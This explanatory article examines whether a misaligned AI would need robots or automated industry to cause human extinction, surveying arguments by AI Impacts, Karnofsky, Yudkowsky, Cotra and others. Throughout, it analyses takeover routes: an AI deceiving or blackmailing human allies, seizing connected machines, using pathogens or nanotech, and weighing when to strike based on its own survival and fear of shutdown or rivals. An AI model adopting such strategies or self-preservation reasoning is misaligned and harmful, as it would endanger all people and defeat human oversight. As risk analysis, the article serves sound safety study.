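# Does AI need physical-world capability to cause human extinction?

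## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI could kill all of humanity before robots and automated industry can do the physical work that people do now. Today's AI systems are software that runs on chips in data centers and affects the world mainly by sending text, code and commands to people and machines elsewhere. About eight billion people live across the continents and thousands of islands, and some of them mine the ores, make the chips and run the power stations that the software depends on. An AI that set out to kill everyone would therefore have to reach all of these people and then keep running without their work.

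The worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI may lack physical-world capability, meaning the ability to move, make, repair and destroy things through robots, factories, laboratories or other equipment. Sceptics think that until these machines exist, AI could not cause human extinction, or at least would have no reason to. Others reply that an AI could get people to do the physical work, or that people will build the machines anyway.

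### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction means the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this definition strictly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived, and if the survivors could no longer have children, extinction would come only when the last of them died. They also point out that people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and could in some cases adapt after institutions collapsed. So a process that wrecked civilization would need another mechanism to kill the survivors.

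Killing most people is much easier than causing extinction. If a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of humanity, eight million people would still be alive, and the physical difficulty of extinction lies largely in killing them too. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger count both human extinction and the end of civilization as "catastrophic outcomes". This is reasonable for a catalogue of dangers, but it obscures the step that matters most here, from a catastrophe with survivors to one with none.

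Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. Power they gain through trade doesn't count if they largely keep their side of the deals. Killing people is one way to take over, but it may not be the easiest. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), gives the example of the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people before the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The example shows that an attacker can gain control with far fewer deaths than extermination would require. It doesn't show that control needs little physical force, since the Germans had bombers and an invading army.

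Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer their future, whether or not they die. It can happen without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people becoming "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" because AI gradually replaces them as workers, managers and officials. The paper distinguishes a relative form, in which people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three mechanisms: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future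 (disenfranchisement).

Suppose somebody proved that no AI could cause extinction without robots. How much safer would that make anyone? Sienicki and Sienicki offer a convenient notation. They write the overall existential outcome, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's future, as a union of three events:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

E_bio is biological extinction, E_civ is an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and E_agency is permanent disempowerment. The proof would reduce the probability of E_bio to zero for as long as there were no robots, but it would not change the probability of E_civ or E_agency. Extinction could still happen later, because an AI that had already taken over could have the robots built. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan.

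### What makes a constraint binding

A binding constraint is the requirement that limits an outcome, so relaxing it changes what is possible while relaxing the others does not. If someone has enough flour for ten cakes but only enough eggs for three, eggs are the binding constraint. Buying more eggs would allow up to ten cakes, while buying only more flour would still allow three.

Economists use the idea to decide which reforms are worth a government's effort. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) mentions a country with very high taxes on international borrowing. Abolishing them might do almost nothing for growth if a shortage of investments worth making is holding the economy back. In the paper's model, each distortion has a multiplier, λ, which measures the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. λ is zero where a constraint doesn't bind, and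 the size of a distortion is a poor guide to its λ.

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI would need some way of acting on matter to kill people. The dispute is over whether people could do the work in place of robots. If hired people could do everything the robots would have done, keeping robots scarce would add little safety. But if the AI can't get some necessary job done by paying, deceiving or coercing people, robots may well be essential. An obvious example is keeping the machines running once there are no people left.

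### Reach and survival

The claim that AI needs physical-world capability to cause extinction combines two requirements, and people on both sides often shift from one to the other when they argue about it.

The reach requirement is the need to kill even the people who are scattered, isolated or hiding. Turchin and Denkenberger's example of a computer virus with some AI in it illustrates how much more reach extinction requires than a global danger does. They note that the virus could become a global danger if the hardware it infected were spread across the globe or could act at global range. A handful of nuclear control systems might be enough for that. For extinction, they describe the virus affecting billions of sophisticated and largely autonomous robots.

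The survival requirement is that the AI must keep running after the people who maintain it are dead, regardless of how they died.

An AI could meet either requirement without the other. If it used a weapon that killed everyone on Earth within a month, it would fully meet the reach requirement, but it would stop running soon afterward as power stations failed and data centers shut down. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the same point about conflicts in general, noting that making the other side lose is not enough to win because both sides can lose. An AI whose robots ran every mine, factory and power line it depends on would no longer need people, but it might lack the means or the wish to kill those living in remote fishing villages and mountain valleys.

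The two requirements are connected, because an AI that can't maintain itself has to finish killing people before its hardware fails. One that can maintain itself has no such deadline, and may not have to hunt anyone at all. Greenblatt thinks that if the AI had no goal of keeping people alive, the most likely cause of death after a takeover would be industrial expansion that made the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. So a large enough automated industry could, given years, meet the reach requirement as well, whereas a weapon that reached everyone would not keep the AI running.

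### From the mine to the running model

How hard the survival requirement is to meet depends on what people now do to keep AI running. The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI: mines, chip plants, power stations, data centers, and the people and machines that work in them.

Chipmaking starts with mining very pure quartz and many metals. Much of the mining is mechanized, but people still have to be on site to do what the machines can't. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a published conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee uses the example of a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99 percent of a job there, but a person would still have to be at that mine for the remaining one percent. Plants then refine silicon and slice it into wafers, and technicians tend the furnaces and saws.

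The wafers go to a chip plant, or fab, where lithography machines use light to print circuits on them. A few companies dominate this part of the supply chain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes one dominant supplier of AI chips, which relies on another dominant company to fabricate them, in plants that need components from still other firms. Lee thinks routine work inside a fab is probably already automated. Fabs still need people because machines break, sometimes in the middle of the night, and because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings on a certain machine prevent a certain fault. This is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers hold and nobody has written down. Lee doubts that outsiders could recover it quickly. His informed guess is that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left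 the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

Finished chips need a building, which construction crews put up, wire and fit with cooling. Drivers and loaders bring the equipment, and cable crews climb poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it to the network. Power station staff keep the electricity coming, and factories make replacement parts for the grid. The model can run only once all this is in place, and even then it can't change a failed fan. AI Impacts puts the lifespan of the chips at about five to seven years, so an AI that lost its suppliers would have fewer and fewer working chips. A power failure would stop it much sooner.

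Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR who took part in the conversation with Lee, guesses that the total is tens of millions of people. She says she doesn't know the number and would like somebody to map the whole stack and find out. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that any such count is difficult because the stack has no clear edge. Making chips requires ores, and supplying ores requires trucks, so it soon becomes hard to separate the machinery that supports AI from the rest of the economy.

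AI could also work with less physical infrastructure than it uses today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that AI's unusual dependence on this infrastructure would fall if capable systems came to need fewer resources. Even if nobody had built any robots, an AI that could run on a modest number of ordinary chips would need less to survive, at least until the chips wore out.

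### Impossible, irrational or only delayed

People who say that AI needs robots to cause extinction may mean any of three things, and the differences are large.

On the strongest reading, AI can't cause human extinction without robots, whatever it wants. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, records a version from one speaker that uses both requirements. The speaker argues that AI systems can't sustain themselves without human infrastructure, so they wouldn't survive a collapse of civilization, but some people would, because exterminating such a widespread species is extremely hard. The argument is weak because it assumes the killing would stop when civilization collapsed. If whatever caused the collapse kept spreading by itself, the AI would stop working too late to save the survivors. A 2025 study from the think tank RAND is more guarded.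 Its author, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American that extinction would be "immensely challenging" for an AI, which would have to gain control of key physical systems.

A weaker reading grants that an AI might manage to cause human extinction but says that doing so would be irrational. AI Impacts writes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI," where TAI means transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society. Even a very capable AI would be relying for its survival on skills it had never tested, such as running a chip plant alone. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* likewise says, "Only suicidal AIs would go down this path." AI Impacts adds that the argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, for which survival matters, and that murder-suicide does exist among humans. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that when present-day models defy people, they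 have usually lapsed into something like a hallucinatory or malicious persona, so a future system might kill everyone even at great risk and harm to itself. If he is right, the argument from the AI's self-interest is much weaker, but the claim that an AI could not cause extinction is unaffected, since a reckless AI still needs a means.

The third reading is that the lack of robots only delays extinction. Cotra takes this view in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026), where she proposes watching for the moment when AI systems could maintain and copy themselves without any living humans. She writes that AIs would have to reach that point before killing "every last person", or they would not survive either. She also thinks it plausible that they could take over the world earlier and keep control while people still did essential physical jobs. This view is compatible with either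 of the others, since causing extinction may be impossible for AI, or merely foolish, only until the machines are in place. Both people and AI systems can shorten that delay.

Different evidence bears on each reading. One workable route to extinction through hired people, hacked equipment or biology would refute the claim of impossibility, even if the AI did not survive afterwards. It would not refute the claim of irrationality, which depends on what goals AI systems have, how consistently they pursue them, and how well they could keep themselves running. Robot production figures, the state of automation in chip plants and forecasts of both matter most to the claim of delay. A robot that could do all of an electrician's work would bring the end of the delay closer, but it would not show whether extinction had been possible without it.

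## The argument that an AI must be able to survive without people

AI Impacts set out the survival requirement as an argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a short post from 2023. The post answers a picture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had put forward a year earlier, in which a machine far cleverer than people wins so completely that everyone on Earth falls over dead within the same second. AI Impacts doesn't dispute that this could happen. It looks at what would become of the machine afterwards, and its reasoning comes down to five premises:

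1. The AI has long-term goals, so it must keep running in order to pursue them.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity from a grid and new chips when the old ones wear out.
3. People run the grid and make the chips, and much of what they know is local and unwritten.
4. If the AI killed these people before testing replacements for them, it would be gambling its goals on skills it had never used.
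5. Testing the replacements means running power stations and chip plants, which people would notice.

If all five premises hold, an AI with long-term goals would not kill everyone in a world like today's. It would first make itself independent of people, who would have a chance to see that happening. Some of the premises are engineering claims, which are the easiest to check. The others concern what the AI wants, how much risk it will accept and how closely people are watching.

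### How long the chips would last

AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts five to seven years. Some of the best public data on how large numbers of GPUs age come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting GPU failures, uses a cleaned record of 19,319 Titan GPUs covering nearly seven years. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 failed by losing their connection to the host computer, together about 22 percent.

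That figure only approximates the chance that a chip dies within seven years. Titan's operators installed GPUs at different times, so the record doesn't follow every chip for the full period, which lowers the figure. But the paper counts the first failure of each GPU, and a position in the machine could fail several times, so a recorded failure didn't always mean a dead chip.

Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports that more than 95 percent of GPUs in the best-cooled third of Titan survived three years. After six years, the survival rate was above 90 percent in the coolest positions and a little over 60 percent in the warmest. If chips failed at a constant rate, half would still work after about eight years in the warmest positions and about forty in the coolest. Chips may well fail faster as they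 age, so forty years is probably an overestimate.

There is less evidence on newer chips, and most of it comes from the companies that own them. Goedecke reports that Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full use. He also reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia began making in 2020. He traces the popular claim that GPUs last three years at most to an anonymous interviewee, whom investors were probably paying for expert answers. Companies do scrap working chips, because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an AI with no suppliers would have no reason to scrap them.

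Five to seven years is therefore a fair guess at how long a company might keep a chip, but chips can physically last longer. This weakens the second premise, because an AI with a large stock of chips might go a decade or more without making new ones.

But all of those chips sat in cooled buildings with staff. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) studied errors on Delta, a cluster with 206 nodes of A100-generation GPUs, where 320 GPU-hours of work were lost to errors. A small number of long-lasting errors accounted for 91 percent of the loss, and engineers dealt with errors by resetting the whole node. An AI could send a reset command itself, but that wouldn't mend a leaking cooling pipe or restart a power station that had run out of fuel, and these problems would occur years before a shortage of chips.

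### Four objections

AI Impacts grants that an AI might be able to work out how to do everything, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would be weaker evidence of this ability than they seem, since most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

Two comments on the copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* posted to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, dispute this argument. One says that anything able to kill everyone in an instant must already have secured its independence, because such a good planner wouldn't make the obvious mistake of killing people while it still depended on them. This concedes that the AI would become self-sufficient first. The other commenter doubts that people have any know-how that a future AI couldn't recover if it had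 senses and hands at least as good as theirs. This may be right, though how long the recovery would take is disputed. But it assumes that the AI has hands, which are the physical capability it is supposed to be able to do without.

A second objection is that the AI could first practise the skills it would need to survive without people. AI Impacts replies that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. That is true of secret practice, but much less true of practice that people pay for. A chip company that put an AI in charge of a plant, or a utility that had it run substations, would be training it openly, and nobody would need to notice that it was acquiring the whole set of skills. AI Impacts comes close to admitting this when it imagines people asking an AI to show that it can reproduce itself, for example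 by designing self-copying space probes, and calls the request obviously dangerous.

Third, the AI could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who are spread around the world. But most of them would need only wages and good instructions, perhaps through a headset, and would have little reason to ask what the work was ultimately for. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that human labor under AI direction will come before fully autonomous robot factories, because directing people requires advances only in thinking and planning.

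This objection is good against the claim that AI can't gain power without robots, but weaker against the claim that AI can't cause extinction without them, because the workers have to stay alive. If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers is roughly right, an AI could in principle kill more than 99 percent of humanity and keep the rest at work, but that would not be extinction. The LessWrong commenter who thinks a future AI could recover any human know-how also expects that keeping some people around, possibly for several generations, would be the quickest way for an AI to expand and would take the fewest resources.

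The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to kill everyone. The usual argument that an AI would do so relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and removing threats. An AI with only short-term goals has little use for the world's resources. It could still have other motives for killing, as the cases at the end of this section show.

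### The trouble with building ordinary robots

An AI that needs to replace people before it kills them has to build the replacements. A LessWrong post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that this leaves the AI vulnerable either way. People would see ordinary robots and factories and attack them before they were finished, but without them the AI depends on the power grid and a few data centers, which people could bomb, sabotage or switch off. The post suggests that Yudkowsky's scenario relies on molecular machines for this reason, since they could grow quickly and out of sight. Many readers find such machines improbable, and the post examines whether the danger remains without them.

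In this scenario, the AI first takes over one country, which it rules through human puppets. It has robots build more robots there, largely underground, with chip plants as the main difficulty. It attacks everyone else only after that. According to the same post, the construction would take around one year and the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy, though hiding it could be difficult.

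Those two figures are hard to believe together. The post gives no calculation for the year, and it would be unprecedented for one country to secretly match the whole world's output in that time. The size is probably also larger than necessary, because most of the world economy feeds, houses, moves and entertains people, which an AI that only had to maintain itself could leave out. A smaller economy would be easier to hide and quicker to build, so correcting the size makes the scenario somewhat more plausible.

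The dilemma also assumes that people would treat a robot factory as a threat. They might order the robots themselves, in which case visibility would not hurt the AI. The post is most useful for distinguishing three things an AI might do. It could kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people, without robots. To go on existing in a world without people, it would need machines that work without human help.

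### Rebuilding from what is left

A commenter on the AI Impacts post accepts that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but complains that the post does nothing to show how long. The commenter also thinks the post leaves out obvious partial solutions because it doesn't approach the problem from the perspective of an AI trying to solve it.

The most important of these is to rebuild afterwards. Suppose everyone died at once, leaving one capable AI on a chip, a solar panel to power it and two robots it controls. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centers. Each chip would run another copy of the AI, and the robots could build more robots from salvaged parts. Nobody would be competing for the materials. Restarting chipmaking might take decades, but the AI would have that long, and it could use simple, very slow methods that companies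 reject because they have to make a profit.

This changes the fourth premise, because an AI that planned to rebuild wouldn't have to be self-sufficient on the day everyone died, only by the time its leftover supplies ran out. The fifth premise is also weaker, because a shed with solar panels, batteries, spare parts and a few robots is far easier to overlook than a chip plant.

It would still be a gamble, and an AI would need a reason to take it. One reason is that waiting is also risky. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. People might also shut the first one down.

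The choice can be put in symbols. Let *s* be the chance that the AI survives and rebuilds if it strikes early. Let *w* be the chance that, if it waits, it reaches self-sufficiency before people shut it down or a rival displaces it. If both routes lead to the same prize and the AI cares about nothing else, striking early is the better choice only when

*s* > *w*

If *s* is one in ten, waiting would have to fail more than nine times in ten. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might face such odds.

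But the AI could also take control and leave the workers alive. If its chance of lasting success that way is *t*, striking early is the best option only if *s* is larger than both *w* and *t*. An AI able to kill eight billion people at once could probably stop a few dozen laboratories from building a rival, and it would keep the workers it depends on. So fear of a rival gives an AI a reason to seize control early, but a reason to kill everyone early only in special circumstances, where killing is much easier than governing. Such circumstances are possible, because an AI would have to keep watching the people it ruled.

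### What the first year would take

How large is *s*? Nobody has measured it, but it helps to follow the smallest workable remnant through its first twelve months.

An AI that outlived people would first need electricity. With nobody to refuel power stations or repair faults, grids would start to fail, probably within days in many places. An AI that controlled the switches might slow this down by cutting off every customer except its own data centers. Backup generators would run until their tanks were empty. After that, whatever was left of the AI would have to run on a supply separate from the grid. Many rooftop solar systems shut off automatically when the grid goes down, so someone would have to rewire the panels and add batteries. A competent electrician could do this with common parts, but a robot would have to do it before its own battery ran out, unless the AI had arranged for people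 to do it beforehand.

The power the remnant needs depends on how many chips it takes to run an AI capable of solving these problems. A data-center chip draws roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. Solar panels average perhaps 15 percent of their rated output over the year, so one chip needs six or seven kilowatts of panels, about what fits on a house roof, and a battery for the night. An AI that can run on one chip could have thousands of possible refuges. If it takes a thousand chips working together, the remnant needs a small solar farm with a working data center beside it, and far fewer places have both. Either setup is harder to power in winter, when panels produce less.

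The AI would also need robots to do physical work. If each robot has an even chance of breaking down permanently within a year, an AI with two robots has a one in four chance of losing both in that time. With twenty, the chance of losing them all would be about one in a million if the breakdowns were independent. They wouldn't be, because robots of the same model tend to wear out the same joint, and a flood or fire could destroy the whole group. Having twenty robots would still be much safer than having two, and an AI that could reach a warehouse full of new ones would be much safer again.

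The robots must also replace themselves. Their number grows only if each one builds or repairs more than one other before it fails. A robot assembled from car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and the robots it built would be clumsier still, so eventually they might be unable to build more. Salvaging finished robots and fitting them with spare parts avoids that problem until the salvage runs out.

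Meanwhile the robots would have to travel on blocked roads, get into locked buildings, lift servers out of racks and bring them back undamaged. They would have to keep dust and water away from the equipment and deal with unexpected faults. Communication networks would fail along with the grid, so the AI would have to control its robots over local radio links, and copies of it elsewhere couldn't help.

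This first year would require ordinary repair work but no chipmaking. On the Titan figures, most of the chips would still work at the end of the year and for years afterwards, provided the remnant kept them cool. Chipmaking is the hardest industry to replace and the one the AI Impacts argument relies on most, but it is also the one that can be delayed longest.

The reply refutes the claim that an AI needs a complete automated economy before it could kill everyone and survive. It doesn't show that an AI could survive without robots. With no people or robots to maintain it, a data center with its own solar power would run until its first serious fault. Between those extremes, *s* depends on how many capable robots exist when the people die and how well they handle unfamiliar repairs, so it will rise as companies deploy more and better robots.

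The remnant would also need everyone to be dead already. A few survivors with hammers could end the project in its first month, and two robots that had to stay near a solar panel couldn't go looking for them.

### Cases the argument does not cover

Even if every premise held, the argument would apply only to an AI that wants to survive, judges its position correctly and makes the decision itself.

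An AI with short-term goals doesn't fit this description. If its task ended on Friday, it would need electricity only until Friday. AI Impacts is right that such a system would lack the usual reason for seizing resources. It could still be dangerous if somebody gave it a destructive task, or if it pursued a harmless one with no regard for the damage.

An AI could also misjudge its own abilities. A comment under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. This successor plays the part of an evil machine without thinking through the consequences, and seizes a lot of computing power and electricity. When it later needs maintenance, it calls the people responsible, but nobody is there to answer.

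The commenter's argument requires a system capable enough to do great harm but not capable enough to avoid harming itself. Such systems could exist, because AI abilities are uneven. But a system too careless to plan for its own power supply would probably also be too careless to kill everyone on every island, so it is much more likely to cause a disaster with many survivors than one with none.

People could use AI to kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts such events by who intends them, with a story for each type: a state, another institution, a few individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. When individuals intend the killing, the AI's interest in surviving matters only if it leads the AI to refuse, and the software has to work only until the attack is over. In the paper's story about individuals, small groups who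 want humanity gone rehearse in simulated worlds until they have removed the mistakes from their plan. The story includes little detail about the physical means, so it illustrates a motive but doesn't show whether the plan could work.

Their other four stories involve many robots. In the story where the AI itself intends the killing, it first builds a self-contained robot economy and turns on the remaining people only when it no longer needs them, which fits the AI Impacts argument. Critch and Tsimerman also count the death of "almost all" humans as omnicide, so some of their endings would fall short of extinction.

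Finally, people could die as a side effect of what an AI does for other reasons. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die in the process. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, an economy of machines covers farmland with solar panels because that pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining people eventually starve. No AI in this example decides to kill humanity, so an argument about whether that decision would be rational doesn't apply. But the machines already mine, build and repair without human help, so the AI would have been able to survive without people before the famine began.

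## The argument that an AI could act through hired people, networks and biology

The usual reply to the sceptics is that an AI might never need robots of its own. It could hire people to do physical work, send commands to the many machines that already accept them over the internet, and use living cells, which copy themselves without a factory.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Only killing everyone would be extinction, so his argument could be correct even if people survived.

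Karnofsky doesn't assume that AI becomes much cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that the danger would come from numbers, because training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by Cotra, he supposes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training could then run the system for

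10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Its owner could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Both inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Karnofsky notes that the report's central estimates would give an even larger number. But if a system this capable took only 10^26 operations to train and still needed 10^14 per second to run, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies, roughly the staff of one large company. They would have to earn or steal the means to run many more copies before they outnumbered humans.

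Karnofsky explains how an AI could be dangerous without a body by comparing AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and so should worry about disembodied AIs too. The comparison works well as an argument that AIs could gain power, but badly as an argument that they could cause extinction. The people on the other planet have their own farms and power stations, so they would survive if everyone on Earth died, while an AI depends on servers on Earth that the people it would be attacking keep running.

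### Paying, persuading and threatening people

In Karnofsky's account, the AIs first need somewhere to run where nobody will switch them off. They recruit human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them, or honestly promising to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. They give these allies valuable inventions or ways to make money, and the allies rent servers and buy property. Since the property officially belongs to people, the authorities would find it hard to see what was going on. The AIs then expand this "AI headquarters" by buying more computers and building factories, until they can produce enough military equipment or advanced weapons to overpower everyone else.

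Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs running on them as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI that escaped in such a world could copy itself with little competition for the hardware.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* concludes that an AI would be dangerous even without the abilities that many readers find hard to believe. The AI it describes has no nanotechnology beyond what biology already does, can't greatly improve itself, and persuades people no better than the best human con artist. It does have speed, memory, skill at planning and an explicit goal of making Earth uninhabitable. According to the essay, the danger also depends on the AI's surroundings. It could do very little from a data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle or in 17th-century London,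 because it needs a society in which strangers can rent computing power almost anonymously and do business without meeting.

Such an AI would find it easiest to buy work that looks ordinary. An electrician hired to wire a warehouse does the same job whether or not the company's director is real. Work that looks criminal is much harder to buy, because each accomplice who understands the plan might report it. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the rest, a plan with a hundred knowing accomplices has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret, and one with five hundred has less than a 1 percent chance. An AI would therefore want to pay nearly all its workers to build, carry and install things whose purpose they couldn't guess.

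That is enough to do a lot of harm, but hired people can't meet the reach requirement by themselves. Few would knowingly help to kill everyone, including their own families, and any who did would still be alive at the end, so something other than a worker would have to kill them. For the survival requirement, hired people can stand in for robots only until the extinction.

The AIs in Karnofsky's story also need physical capability. They use allies to get factories, robots and weapons, and he mentions AIs working with unwitting people to manufacture robots that contain hidden means of control. Nintil likewise expects that the AI would eventually have to give people orders "and plausibly build robots". Both make a good case that an AI could begin without physical capability, but neither shows that it could cause human extinction without acquiring it.

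### Machines that are already connected

Connected machines can all act at once, unlike hired people, who act slowly and one at a time and may ask what the job is for. Karnofsky thinks AIs might end up operating many cars, drones and weapons simply because people find this useful. They might also break into computer systems widely enough to disable or control most other people's equipment, or trick a company into believing its AIs were working for it while they used its servers for themselves.

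Much of what an AI could take over this way is computing power. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described an AI seizing all the poorly defended computers on the internet, and suggested that such a "resource bonanza" might let it start improving itself much faster. Those computers would increase the AI's capacity to think without giving it any new way to act physically.

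A connected machine can do only what its designers built it to do. An intruder might crash a car or stop a pump, but can't make either of them replace a cable. Connected machines don't meet the reach requirement, because they are concentrated where infrastructure is, and the people hardest to kill live where there is least of it. A failure of every water plant and power line in the world would be a disaster for cities but would barely affect some herders and fishing communities. Nuclear weapons can destroy much more, but that doesn't establish that they could kill everyone.

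An AI that attacks infrastructure also makes its own survival harder, because it depends on that infrastructure too. Controlling a power station's machines helps an AI run the station but does little to help with repairs.

So at present this route meets neither requirement. It is also the route that improves most as people connect more robots, since an AI that took over a million general-purpose robots would have a workforce. The claim that an AI needs robots would still be true then, but it would be little reassurance because the robots would already exist.

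Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the AIs act together. Different AIs might have different goals, and some might expect to gain more by warning people. One answer is that developers build them in similar ways, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble us. That seems reasonable for copies of one system but much less certain for systems from rival companies. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that rebels in civil wars often go from waiting to fighting very quickly. People can also start fighting quickly, and nearly all of them would be on the same side against an AI, unlike in a civil war.

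### Yudkowsky's rapid infrastructure

Biology and molecular machines are the most ambitious route, because anything that copies itself could spread to places where an AI has no workers or equipment. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI would look for what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to change the outside world quickly and on a large scale. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that build things, including copies of themselves, from individual atoms. These machines would work fast because they are small, and they would never run short of precise parts, since all atoms of a given kind are alike.

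He imagined an AI getting this technology about a week after it became able to work out how proteins fold. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do more than 19,000 years' worth of thinking in a week. After that, he wrote, events would happen on the AI's timescale, and it wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail.

Yudkowsky said that he was imagining this path and that there might be better ones. He also defended the assumption of near-absolute power as a cautious one for designers, arguing that if an AI would hurt people given magic, its design is wrong whether or not magic exists. That is a sensible rule for building AI, just as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect. But the assumption is a safety margin, not a forecast, so it isn't evidence of what an AI could really do in a week.

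By 2022, Yudkowsky was stating this as a forecast. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he wrote that a smart enough system with a moderately good connection to the world would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI gets an unsuspecting person to do a little lab work, which it uses to develop tiny machines that live on sunlight and air, spread around the planet and kill everyone at the same moment. He called the example a lower bound because a system smarter than him should be able to think of something better.

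The example would clearly meet the reach requirement, because a machine that takes its raw materials from the air can get to an island or a mountain valley without a road. Whether it would meet the survival requirement depends on what else the machines can make. A device that only copies itself and kills would leave the AI in a data center with no staff, just as an engineered disease would. The independence Yudkowsky describes would require something much more general, a tiny factory that can also produce chips, cables and generators, or replacements for all of them.

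Ordinary biology gives an AI less. A pathogen, like those in RAND's study, can copy itself and travel, so it is the most plausible way to kill very large numbers of people without robots. It might still miss people who are isolated, resistant or well protected, so it may not fully meet the reach requirement, and it does not help with survival.

A general-purpose molecular factory is a physical-world capability, because it can move, make and destroy things. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI wouldn't need robots that people would notice, but it would still need to get machinery before it could operate without humans. He and the sceptics disagree mostly about how long getting that machinery would take and whether anyone would notice.

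### What living cells prove

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that tiny self-copying factories must be possible because many already exist in nature. Algae are around a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. A ribosome will build almost any protein it gets instructions for, and some proteins make other materials, such as bone.

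The doubling matters most here. A cell that size weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it doubled once a day and nothing held it back, its descendants would weigh about a tonne after sixty days. In practice, something always limits the growth. Algae run out of light or nutrients, and other organisms eat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an engineer could do better than nature. Evolution is unlikely to make several changes at once when each is useless alone. If a useful trait needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so evolution can hardly select for the combination. An engineer can make all five changes together. They also point out that proteins mostly hold their folded shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, so stronger machines ought to be possible.

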